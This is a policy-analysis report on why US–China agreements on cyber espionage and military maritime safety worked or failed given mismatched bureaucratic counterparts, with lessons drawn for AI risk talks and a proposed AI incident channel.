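# Who could speak for China: counterparts in the 2015 US–China cyber understanding and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, and the lessons for AI talks

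## China's agencies, the two agreements and the problem of finding a counterpart

In diplomacy, a *counterpart* is the official or agency that one government assigns to deal with a particular official or agency of another. Pairings between the United States and China often work poorly because the Chinese officials who meet foreigners tend to have little power over the people whose conduct is in dispute. American negotiators had this problem with commercial hacking, which the two countries addressed in a 2015 understanding, and with dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, which they addressed in a 1998 agreement. They have had it again in the talks on artificial intelligence (AI) that began in 2024.

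In September 2015 President Xi Jinping sent Meng Jianzhu, who ran the Communist Party commission in charge of the police and civilian intelligence, to Washington as his special envoy, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). Thirteen days after Meng's last meetings there, Barack Obama and Xi announced a deal on hacking. In May 2024 Chinese diplomats met American technology officials in Geneva for the first intergovernmental talks on AI, but little came of it. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the two countries had reached only one concrete understanding on AI by mid-2026, a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By mid-2026 the two countries had also gone more than two years without official AI talks, which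 Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of the technology.

*U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, records that Obama warned shortly before Xi's visit that his government was ready to take countermeasures over Chinese hacking. That threat may explain the 2015 deal as well as Meng's rank does, so the contrast is not enough to show that the Americans got a deal because they had found the right man. To judge how much rank mattered, one first has to know who in Beijing can give orders to whom.

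### Who can give orders to whom

The premier leads the State Council, China's cabinet, which oversaw 21 ministries at the start of 2025, according to Lawrence's *China Primer*. Foreign governments deal mostly with those ministries. But as Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, real political power lies with the party. The party exercises it through commissions of senior leaders, to which the ministries report, and through party committees inside the ministries. An American meeting a Chinese minister is therefore usually talking to someone who takes direction from a body that is not at the meeting.

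Eight bodies matter for the two agreements and the AI talks.

| Body | What it does | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|
| Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Party body that oversees the police, civilian intelligence, prosecutors and courts | The Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leaders |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | National police, including cybercrime | The State Council on paper; the Political and Legal Affairs Commission in practice |
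| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Main civilian intelligence service, with hackers of its own | The State Council on paper; the Political and Legal Affairs Commission in practice |
| Central Military Commission (CMC) | Party body that commands the armed forces | Xi, its chairman |
| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | The armed forces, which also have hacking units | The CMC |
| Ministry of National Defense (MND) | Military diplomacy; signs agreements but commands no forces | The State Council on paper; the CMC in practice |
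| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | The diplomatic service | The State Council, and a party commission for foreign affairs |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet regulator and lead author of the binding rules on AI | A party commission for cyberspace |

Accounts of who directs the police and the intelligence service in practice rest partly on inference. Costello (2016), in *Chinese Intelligence Agencies*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress, wrote that outsiders presume the Political and Legal Affairs Commission to be the real authority over both ministries' intelligence work, but that it was unclear who finally sets the priorities. The commission's formal reach is easier to document. Its secretary, the Politburo member Chen Wenqing, told a central meeting on the work of courts, prosecutors and police what he expected of them in 2025, China Daily reported. The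 post can also involve dealing with foreigners. In May 2026 Chen gave the keynote address at a security conference in Moscow, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chen Wenqing Attends the 14th International Meeting of High Representatives* (2026). Authority is also divided below the ministries. Costello noted that the local bureaus of the MSS report both to the ministry and to local governments and party committees, so the minister is not the only authority over their officers.

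The military sits outside this arrangement. China's National Defense Law makes the PLA loyal to the party, not to the constitution or the central government (*Understanding the Vulnerabilities in China's New Joint Force*), and the PLA takes its orders from the CMC. The MND has a much smaller role than the Pentagon, which foreigners take to be its equivalent. China created it specifically to deal with foreign militaries, and it has no independent authority (Erickson 2009). For years, the defense minister's usual seat on the CMC partly made up for this by giving him direct access to Xi. In the summer of 2024, the party left the then minister, Admiral Dong Jun, off the commission. Defense One's *Did China just demote its defense ministry?* (2024) described this as an apparent demotion of the whole ministry that would likely complicate military ties with the United States.

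Diplomats are in an even weaker position on AI. The MFA can speak for China abroad on broad principles, but the Asia Society analysis finds that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the MPS or the PLA. It also cannot command the MSS, a fellow ministry that answers to a different party commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* listed "stove-piping" (agencies working within their own chains of command and little with each other) and the distorting effect of bureaucratic rank among the system's standing problems. A diplomat who makes a request of the police or the military faces both problems.

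The CAC is closer to power because it doubles as the office of the party's cyberspace commission, whose chair is Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. But as far as Sheehan can tell, it has little experience of dealing with foreign officials on technical or regulatory questions. He sees the same tension across the Chinese AI bureaucracy, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, and those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk. He says parts of his account are informed speculation, because turf fights in Beijing are hard to follow from outside.

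### Counterpart mismatch and its three gaps

A *counterpart mismatch* occurs when the designated counterpart in a negotiation lacks the power to make promises, to control the conduct at issue, or to respond when something goes wrong. This report separates these three gaps to compare the hacking, maritime and AI cases; neither government sorts its officials this way.

*Authority to commit* is the power to make a promise that the rest of the government will treat as settled. A car salesman who needs his manager's approval after agreeing on a price does not have it. Xi clearly had this authority in 2015. He made the promise on hacking in public, first in a speech in Seattle and then beside Obama in Washington, so no ministry could later treat it as a delegation's private view.

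*Control over the conduct* is the power to order the people engaged in the disputed activity, whether hackers, pilots, ship captains or AI developers, to stop or change what they are doing. A negotiator without it can make a promise sincerely and still be unable to keep it. Even a leader with full formal authority may lack this control. Xi chairs the CMC, yet within a month of the 2015 announcement, Rollins and colleagues reported that some observers doubted whether the announcement reflected the PLA's intentions.

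*Authority to respond* is the power to answer a call or request during an incident without waiting for permission from above. A night clerk who can answer a call about a burst pipe, but can't send for a plumber until the manager wakes, lacks this authority. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Whoever answers for China will need standing permission to give a useful reply, which setting up the channel does not provide.

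These gaps should be kept apart because they call for different remedies, which can conflict. If the other side cannot commit, it makes sense to ask for someone more senior, but seniority helps much less with the other two gaps. A Politburo member who can ensure that a promise is kept will not be on duty when two aircraft nearly collide, and a naval officer who could resolve that incident in minutes should not be making promises for the state. People who disagree about whom Americans should meet in Beijing are probably, in some cases, thinking of different gaps.

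The definition of mismatch does not cover unwillingness. An official who has all three powers and still breaks a promise is acting in bad faith or on orders, and a better choice of counterpart would not have helped. Mismatch and unwillingness can look the same from Washington, which makes mismatch easy to allege but hard to prove. An unanswered call, for example, could mean that the duty officer isn't allowed to pick up or that the leadership prefers silence.

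The other is ignorance. The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who know how to test advanced AI models lack political standing and those with standing lack the technical knowledge. This gap is a serious obstacle to technical talks, and the analysis gives it much of the blame for the failure of the Geneva channel. It is still a different problem from a mismatch, because an official with authority can bring experts along, but experts cannot supply missing authority.

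### The two agreements

Obama and Xi announced the *2015 cyber understanding* on September 25, 2015, during Xi's state visit. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for companies' competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover spying on each other's governments. They also agreed to respond in good time to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and they created the High-Level Joint Dialogue, a ministerial meeting on cybercrime planned for twice a year, with a hotline. The understanding was a political promise with no legal force. Obama called it a "common understanding" (Business Insurance, 2015), and each government published its own list of what the leaders had agreed. USITO's *State Visit Outcomes Include US-China Cyber Space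 Cooperation* summarized the Chinese list.

Defense Secretary William Cohen and the Chinese defense minister, General Chi Haotian, signed the older agreement, the *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (MMCA), in Beijing on January 19, 1998, on behalf of the Department of Defense and the MND. Its purpose, according to the text in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, is to give the two countries' naval and air forces a stable channel for consulting about their activities at sea. An admiral or general from each side leads a delegation to an annual meeting of two or three days, and working groups of specialists study particular topics between meetings. The agreement took effect on signature, and either side can end it with three months' notice. The State Department published it as number 12924 in its official series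 of treaties and other international acts, under the title *Maritime matters, military safety* (1998), which marks it as a formal international agreement. It is still in use. CGTN (2026) reported a working group meeting in Hawaii on May 28 and 29, 2026.

The MMCA has more legal weight than the cyber understanding but commits the two countries to less. It is a formal agreement, but it obliges the two ministries only to talk, and Article V makes even that subject to the availability of funds. It does not specify how close pilots may fly. The cyber understanding rules out a whole category of state conduct but is not legally binding.

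The two agreements also differ in who takes part on the Chinese side. For the cybercrime dialogue, the White House listed the MPS, the MSS, the Ministry of Justice and the state internet office, which is the CAC under its government name. The list did not include the PLA, although American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for hacking companies and other organizations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The ministry that signed the MMCA commands no one, but officers of the PLA's navy and air force attend the talks, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's (2021) announcement of that year's session. Those officers belong to the services whose crews fly the planes and sail the ships, even if they do not command the crews themselves.

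### Divided authority in Washington

Chinese negotiators have a version of the same complaint. The secretary of homeland security and the attorney general co-chaired the American side of the cybercrime dialogue, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies also took part. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane in April 2001, a Defense Department memo set out a suspension of contacts with the PLA. The White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead approved contacts case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. A Chinese officer that spring could reasonably have been unsure which part of the American government set the policy on military contacts.

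Responsibility for AI is at least as scattered on the American side as on the Chinese side. Bessent leads the American side from the Treasury, which has traditionally had little influence on AI policy. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the government's largest concentration of expertise in testing advanced models, but it has no power over whether companies release them, and its arrangements with the leading companies are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job. The Asia Society analysis, which describes the dismissal, concludes that no American institution clearly owns model evaluation, release decisions or risk diplomacy with China.

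The United States also has a gap in control, and it may be wider than China's. Private firms build the most capable American models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages them to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but does not require it. The government has some power over these firms. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from one Anthropic model, Fable 5. But if an American negotiator promised Beijing that a company would hold back a dangerous system, no agency would have clear authority to order the company to do so.

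Elections add a difficulty with no close Chinese parallel. American agencies change much of their leadership every four years, so Chinese officials may spend two years getting to know a counterpart who is gone by the third. The State Department's special envoy for critical and emerging technology helped lead the American team in Geneva in 2024, but neither that post nor the Geneva channel survived the next change of administration. Sheehan points out that the United States also cannot simply choose whom it meets in Beijing, because each side bargains over the other's delegation as well as its own.

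## Four explanations of why agreements with China hold or fail

How hard Washington should bargain over which Chinese officials it meets depends on why agreements with China hold. Some specialists think an agreement holds when the right officials make it. Others think it holds for as long as Xi wants it to, whoever makes it. Still others put more faith in working-level officials who meet regularly, and skeptics doubt that talks restrain Beijing much. Few people hold only one of these views.

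### Matching authority

The matching-authority explanation is that an agreement holds when the body that makes the promise also controls the conduct. A promise reaches the people it is supposed to restrain through a chain of command, and in China different chains of command mostly meet only near the top. If a police minister promises something about military hackers, the promise has to go up to Xi and back down through the CMC, and it may not reach the hackers.

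For AI, the fullest statement of this view is the Asia Society analysis of June 2026, which rests on the expertise-authority gap. Governing advanced AI takes technical testing, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval, and both governments divide these jobs among different agencies. The analysis concludes that, without capable agencies to support it, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process." A channel lets the two governments reach each other, but a process also needs officials who can test a model, agree on what level of danger is unacceptable, win the support of the economic and security agencies, and make sure someone acts on the result.

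The evidence offered is the Geneva talks of 2024. The Asia Society analysis holds that they did not outlast the Biden administration primarily because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, when the job called for institutions with technical capacity and authority over advanced models. This single case is weak evidence, because a new administration can drop its predecessor's talks whoever staffed them. Sympathetic observers also disagree about which delegation was at fault, which suggests that a mismatch is easy to find once a meeting has failed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the American team as technical experts and blames the mismatch on the political and foreign-policy officials China sent, with whom the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

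The Asia Society analysis treats mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental, and uses bureaucracy to explain why cooperation may fail even when leaders want it. So it doesn't predict that good counterparts will lead governments to agreements they don't want.

People who hold this view try to match each topic to a Chinese body. Sheehan would discuss testing AI models with the CAC, and AI policy as a whole with the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that coordinates it across ministries. He would also like more party commissions to take part. When rumors spread that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, the analyst Paul Triolo said this would help only if both sides also brought people with expertise in AI, cybersecurity and intelligence.

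### Pressure and the leader's will

Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, gave PBS a simpler explanation of the 2015 cyber understanding: the threat of sanctions got the Chinese to negotiate. The cyber policy analyst James Lewis thought the 2014 indictments of Chinese officers had helped too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Quick Reactions to the U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement* also credited the sanctions threat. Two former American officials who took part in the talks told the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that the Chinese gave in because they feared sanctions would taint Xi's visit.

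On this account, Meng Jianzhu's rank matters much less than it appears to. According to the Los Angeles Times, he arrived with a message from Xi that China was willing to stop using state resources to steal business secrets, and a group of junior officials then worked on the terms. If Xi had already made up his mind, he sent Meng because of that decision, and another trusted envoy with the same message might have done just as well. Americans who insisted on meeting Meng's successor in the next dispute would not know whether Xi had made a decision for him to convey.

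The witnesses here are Americans, who have some reason to credit an American threat. In another version of the argument, the threat matters less and Xi's own plans matter more. Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that Xi wanted to crack down on military officials who were using state-sponsored hacking to enrich themselves and their friends. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* supports this version, concluding that China agreed to stop doing what it no longer wanted to do. It cites an investigation by the security firm FireEye, which found that Chinese operations against American targets had fallen from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, months before the deal.

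These two versions lead to different advice. If fear of sanctions moved Xi, Washington should make credible threats. If he was already reining in his hackers, it should look for subjects on which his interests coincide with America's. The two versions are hard to tell apart. In 2015 the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that Beijing would make any crackdown on hackers part of its anti-corruption campaign to avoid appearing to cave to American pressure. Such a crackdown would look much the same from outside whichever version was true.

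Either way, the promise lasts only as long as the calculation behind it holds. Robert Silvers, a former cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, called the 2015 understanding and similar Chinese agreements "fragile" because China might reconsider if it felt cornered on other matters. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thought renewed hacking would be an easy way for Beijing to show displeasure over trade or Taiwan.

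This view explains less well how a decision by Xi reaches the people who do the hacking, which brings back the question of who controls them.

### Regular, narrow contact

Advocates of regular contact ask less of a counterpart. They think working officials who meet on a schedule about one specific danger can reduce it even if they cannot promise much. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draw this lesson partly from the MMCA. They read the precedents as showing that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see practical or strategic value in it. The last condition weakens the case for regular contact, because if both governments already value the talks, their interest may explain why the talks survive better than the schedule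 does.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular talks in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. They wrote it just after Trump and Xi ended a September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. On this view, the missing agreement matters less than whether officials meet again. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, likewise argues that nothing can replace direct contact between the governments, even if it is modest at first. The idea also has support in China, where Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wants practical cooperation alongside competition.

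Keeping contact narrow may also make it easier for officials to respond, because a mid-level official is much more likely to have permission to confirm a fact than to negotiate. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that would carry only factual, technical information and that officials would use routinely between emergencies. Messages would reach technical staff without first going up the political chain.

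MacCarthy and Schonander propose talks without bargaining. Each government would explain how it tests models and limits their dangers, then act for its own reasons. They cite the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government kept humans in control for its own reasons, not because the other had agreed to, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If neither side is trading promises, it matters much less whether a counterpart has the authority to make them. Sheehan also expects few agreements of the "we do X because you've promised to do it too" kind, although he cares a great deal about who attends.

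Beijing often stops talking just when contact would be most useful. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the aircraft collision of 2001. They would put civilian agencies in charge of an AI channel because they think political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military channels. This is hard to reconcile with Godek and Elmgren's use of the MMCA, a military forum, as a model. Political quarrels can disrupt civilian channels too. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended law enforcement and climate talks along with military ones.

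### Doubt

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, listed the ways talks with China fail in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Political crises end them, as Pelosi's visit did. Agreed mechanisms go unused. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for crises, but the PLA did not connect the call. Governments also make promises that nobody can enforce. Kimmel gives the 2015 understanding as an example, calling it "short-lived and unenforceable" because whether a theft broke it depended on the intent behind the theft, and neither country trusted the other to judge intent.

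A better counterpart would not obviously have prevented any of these failures, with the possible exception of the unconnected call.

Intent is hard to establish because, as The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) points out, a ban on commercial espionage is a rule about who ends up using the information. Suppose hackers copy the design of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer sees the same break-in whether the design goes to the Chinese air force, which is ordinary spying that the understanding allows, or to a Chinese company to help it compete, which breaks China's promise.

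Kimmel also describes the view of some American critics of Beijing that China gains from talks even when they produce nothing. They say long negotiations delay changes to arrangements that suit China, and dialogue lets it present itself as a responsible power. Kimmel notes that Washington may have similar reasons to talk without acting. The critics add that China was slow to enforce its earlier cyber and trade commitments. The two sides may also use the same words to mean different things. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he may have meant protecting China's own technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users.

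Kimmel calls these fair points but does not think they make cooperation hopeless. Export controls can stay in economic talks, and the two governments will never agree on censorship, but they could still cooperate on dangers that threaten both countries. This reply works best for subjects on which China would lose by cheating. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that China uses talks to stall, since a government can also stall on a shared danger.

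Before the May 2026 summit, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, took a harder line on formal commitments. Its *AI Dialogue with China* advises talking but signing nothing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, but Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the limits. After the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history while other members held back. R Street expects AI to be even harder to police, because it has no equivalent of tonnage and a research program that complies with a treaty looks just like one that violates it, so a country that kept its word would fall behind.

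The naval treaty doesn't fit the argument about verification very well, because tonnage is fairly easy to count and Japan left openly. The biological weapons case fits much better. But neither case is much help in understanding the two US–China agreements, because Washington gave up so little in them and its main danger was false reassurance. American officials had long maintained that their agencies did not steal secrets to help companies, and the MMCA does not limit either side's forces.

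R Street also agrees on some points with people who favor treaties. It values crisis channels, citing the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It complains that Beijing sent diplomats when engineers and scientists were needed, and it thinks the US Treasury should not set technical norms. So it accepts that counterparts matter for a useful conversation, but it would object to binding limits even if both sides sent ideal delegations.

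### What each explanation predicts

Applied to the two agreements, the four explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What the cyber record should show | What the maritime record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Matching authority | Hacking falls most among groups under the agencies in the dialogue, and least in the PLA, which had no seat | Crews change little unless officers with command over them take part |
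| Pressure and the leader's will | Hacking follows Xi's decisions in every agency, and returns if the threat fades or relations sour | Dangerous encounters rise and fall with Beijing's policy, whether or not the talks meet |
| Regular, narrow contact | China answers requests for help more readily while the dialogue is meeting | Talks resume after quarrels, and encounters become safer during steady contact |
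| Doubt | Theft continues in secret or under another description | China attends when it suits, cancels in protest, and crews behave as before |

The PLA's hackers offer the most useful test, because they answered to Xi but had no part in the dialogue. If they cut back as much as the MSS's hackers did, the choice of ministry probably mattered little. A defender of the matching-authority theory could reasonably reply that Xi made the promise himself and had authority over the PLA. But that makes Xi the counterpart, and the theory is then little help in deciding which ministry Americans should meet.

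Doubt is the hardest of the four explanations to refute, because successful secret theft leaves no record. In 2015, the Council on Foreign Relations proposed a partial solution, watching whether China answered the phone, investigated thefts and made arrests. A government acting in bad faith could stage a few arrests, but a long record of useful answers would be harder to fake.

### Where the disagreement lies

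Part of the dispute is whether Meng's rank or the sanctions threat produced the 2015 deal. Earlier talks in which weaker Chinese officials faced a similar threat would be the most helpful comparison. If those officials could not produce an agreement, Meng's authority probably mattered. If no such threat existed before 2015, the effects of rank and pressure are hard to separate.

The reasons China made the deal may not explain what happened to the hacking afterward. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* lists several possible reasons for an apparent fall. China may have begun cutting back earlier to gain control of its military hackers, or the indictments and the prospect of sanctions may have worked. Hackers may also have moved on to other countries or become better at hiding. If the decline began well before September 2015, that would be evidence against the deal as its cause,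 while better concealment would support the doubters. None of the listed reasons involves the police ministry or its dialogue.

On the maritime side, people disagree about what counts as success. Godek and Elmgren claim that the two governments can keep a dialogue going, but a dialogue can go on for decades without changing how any pilot flies. Comparing encounters in years when the talks were held with those in years when they were suspended would help only partly, because China tends to suspend talks when relations are bad, and bad relations alone could make its crews more aggressive.

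AI presents problems like those behind both agreements. Commercial hacking is deliberate and benefits the country that does it, whereas neither government wants its aircraft to collide. An AI system that escapes human control, or a model stolen by criminals, endangers both countries, much like a collision. When a Chinese company trains its model on the outputs of an American one without permission, the dispute looks more like the one over trade secrets. Elmgren and Koh make roughly this distinction, keeping shared dangers in their proposed channel and sending clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. The mechanism Washington proposed in September 2026 would cover AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). That description could include both kinds of incident.

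Neither comparison accounts for the role of private companies. A navy soon knows when one of its planes is missing, and its crews are ordered to report what happened. But a government may not know that a company has lost control of a model unless the company tells it, and Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' systems for reporting such incidents are underdeveloped.

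## How the 2015 cyber understanding was negotiated, and with whom

### The diplomats' working group

The Americans had tried to negotiate about hacking two years before the 2015 deal, with less senior Chinese officials. The two governments set up a cyber working group in April 2013, and it first met in Washington that July. Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, led the American side and Dai Bing of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. An unnamed State Department official said the group allowed civilian and military officials from both countries to take part, according to GigaLaw's *U.S.-China Cyber Working Group Launches* (2013), so PLA representatives may well have attended in 2013.

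That would not have helped the Americans much. At China's demand, they agreed to separate commercial theft from military cyber warfare and espionage, according to the National University of Singapore (2017). The PLA had so far refused to discuss its cyber operations with the Pentagon, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S., China Talk Cyber Theft at Strategic Dialogue* (2013). The separation made commercial theft a civilian subject, although an American security firm had accused a PLA unit of many of the attacks only five months earlier. Dai had no power to order that unit to stop, and he could hardly discuss stopping it, since China denied that any such hacking took place.

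The group lasted ten months. On May 19, 2014, the Justice Department announced charges against five officers of the PLA's Unit 61398. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers*, it was the department's first indictment of state-sponsored hackers. John Carlin, who then ran the department's National Security Division, described the evidence in a talk that the Federalist Society published as *Book Review* (2019). He said the hacking began at nine in the morning Beijing time, dipped at lunch, and fell off at night, on weekends and on Chinese holidays. According to Carlin, the officers stole design specifications for a pipe from the nuclear company Westinghouse the night before it was to lease the pipe to a Chinese partner. They also took pricing information from the solar company SolarWorld and, after it sued, its litigation strategy.

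Within a day of the indictment's announcement, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman denied that the government, the military or their personnel had ever taken part in stealing trade secrets, and announced that China was suspending the working group, according to the ministry's *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014). In June, a vice foreign minister, Li Baodong, also rejected the American distinction between spying on governments, which Washington considered acceptable, and spying for companies, which it did not, according to Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*. When Secretary of State John Kerry visited Beijing in July, American officials hoped to revive the group but made no progress, according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014). By then China's diplomats had publicly denied the thefts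 and rejected the rule against them as self-serving, which left them little to negotiate about.

### Stolen personnel records and the threat of sanctions

In June 2015, American officials said Chinese hackers had stolen a database of background investigations from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that handles federal employment records. The theft exposed sensitive information on more than 22 million people. It led to calls to cancel Xi's planned state visit or downgrade it to a working meeting, as Adam Segal recalled in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank.

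But the OPM theft was spying on a government, which Washington considered legitimate in principle. According to The Diplomat's *US, China Hold Cyber Talks Before Xi's Visit* (2015), the sanctions the White House was preparing that summer would not have covered it directly. The theft made Washington angrier about Chinese hacking in general, but the administration directed its response at commercial theft.

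After North Korea attacked Sony's film studio in 2014, Carlin recalled, officials found that no executive order allowed sanctions for purely cyber activity. Obama signed one on April 1, 2015. According to Rollins and colleagues, the order let the Treasury freeze the American property of anyone responsible for or complicit in large thefts of trade secrets for commercial advantage, and barred such people from entering the country. Carlin said it could also be used against companies that benefited from the stolen information.

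That last feature mattered because it partly avoided the problem of finding a counterpart. An American official who wanted to stop the hacking through talks needed a counterpart who could give orders to the hackers. Sanctions on a Chinese company that used stolen designs would hurt the company whether the thieves worked for the PLA, the MSS or themselves, and the company would complain to the Chinese leadership.

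On August 30, the Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up a list of Chinese state-owned companies and individuals to punish. Glaser and Vitello wrote in *Xi's First State Visit to US* (2016) that the leak was timed to force action before Xi arrived. The law professor Jack Goldsmith objected to the publicity in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft* (2015). During Meng Jianzhu's visit, officials were still debating whether to impose sanctions before Xi came or use the threat to extract concessions, according to GigaLaw's *Obama Administration Debates Cyberwarfare Sanctions Against China* (2015).

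Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing in late August. According to Glaser and Vitello, she apparently warned that the summit would suffer if China did nothing about commercial theft, and Xi agreed to send a special envoy to find a solution.

### Meng Jianzhu in Washington

Meng arrived on September 9. He sat on the Politburo, the party's body of about 25 leaders, and headed the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission. The Chinese foreign ministry said his delegation included leading officials from the MPS, the MSS, the justice ministry and the CAC. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach important consensus on cyber security* (2015) lists "information technology" instead of the CAC. Neither list includes anyone from the PLA or the MND.

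Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson hosted Meng and convened a meeting between members of Meng's delegation and officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, the FBI and the intelligence agencies, according to the White House readout. The Treasury would have administered any sanctions. Meng also saw FBI Director James Comey at the bureau's headquarters, Rice at the White House, and Kerry. By Xinhua's account, he told the Americans that anyone who carried out cyber attacks or commercial cyber espionage in China was breaking Chinese law and would be held liable. The Diplomat noted that the foreign ministry's summary left out the counter-accusations about American hacking that Chinese statements had usually included since Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance programs in 2013.

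On Friday, September 11, the night before Meng was due to leave, the two sides still had no final terms. Two former American officials who took part later told the Los Angeles Times that a group of junior Chinese officials hurried to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building for a 9 p.m. meeting, but a snag at the Secret Service gatehouse kept them out. The two sides met instead at the Marriott Wardman Park hotel, where about two dozen officials and interpreters exchanged drafts until 3 a.m. Fortune (2015), relying on other newspapers' reports from that week, described an all-night meeting attended by Meng, Kerry, Johnson and Rice. The participants' account is more detailed and fits better with the work of drafting, although the senior officials may have met earlier that evening.

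The hardest point was an American demand that Xi say publicly that China would not help companies steal intellectual property. The Chinese had always denied doing this, and the demand nearly prevented a deal. Beijing eventually agreed, and the Americans said privately that they would not pursue sanctions.

An unnamed American official told the Washington Post that the talks had produced enough of a framework for the visit to go ahead, and that this had clearly been China's goal. But on September 16, Obama told business executives that he was preparing countermeasures, and after the summit he said he was still ready to impose sanctions. Meanwhile, China arrested a handful of hackers, and media reports cited by Rollins and colleagues suggested that the American government had urged it to.

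### The text of September 25

The White House fact sheet on the visit sets out the cyber understanding in four paragraphs. In the first, each side promises to cooperate with the other's requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and stop malicious activity coming from its territory. Each side has to cooperate only as far as national laws and international obligations allow, and will report back on its investigations only "as appropriate." A government that did not want to help could use these qualifications to refuse.

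In the second paragraph, each government makes the famous promise not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that steals intellectual property to give companies or industries a competitive edge. The promise also covers trade secrets and other confidential business data. To prove a violation, an accuser would have to show that someone stole business information by hacking, that a government did it or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was commercial.

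"Conduct" covers a government's own hackers. "Knowingly support" extends the promise to outsiders, such as a criminal gang that a ministry pays or protects, knowing what the gang is stealing. It does not make a government responsible for thieves it knows nothing about. Segal warned that the phrase might just shift the hacking from the PLA and MSS to gangs and other proxies.

The word "knowingly" was especially hard to apply to the PLA. *The Strategist*, an Australian policy site, noted that senior leaders may not have known the full scale of the hacking and that some of it may have been moonlighting by PLA units. If an officer stole a design under orders and then privately sold a copy to a local manufacturer, Beijing could truthfully say it had not knowingly supported the sale, and the two governments could argue over whether China had "conducted" it.

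Under the *intent test*, the understanding covered only theft meant to help companies compete. Neither leader explained where hacking for national security ended and hacking for commercial gain began (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2021), and Segal pointed out that much of the intellectual property hackers steal has both military and civilian uses. The prosecutors of 2014 had avoided this difficulty, at least in the Westinghouse example, by picking a pipe that Carlin said had no military application, but few later cases would be so clear. The test also protected American intelligence agencies. Snowden's documents indicated that they had penetrated Chinese telecommunications companies and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, and the understanding left them free to continue provided they did not aim to give other companies an advantage.

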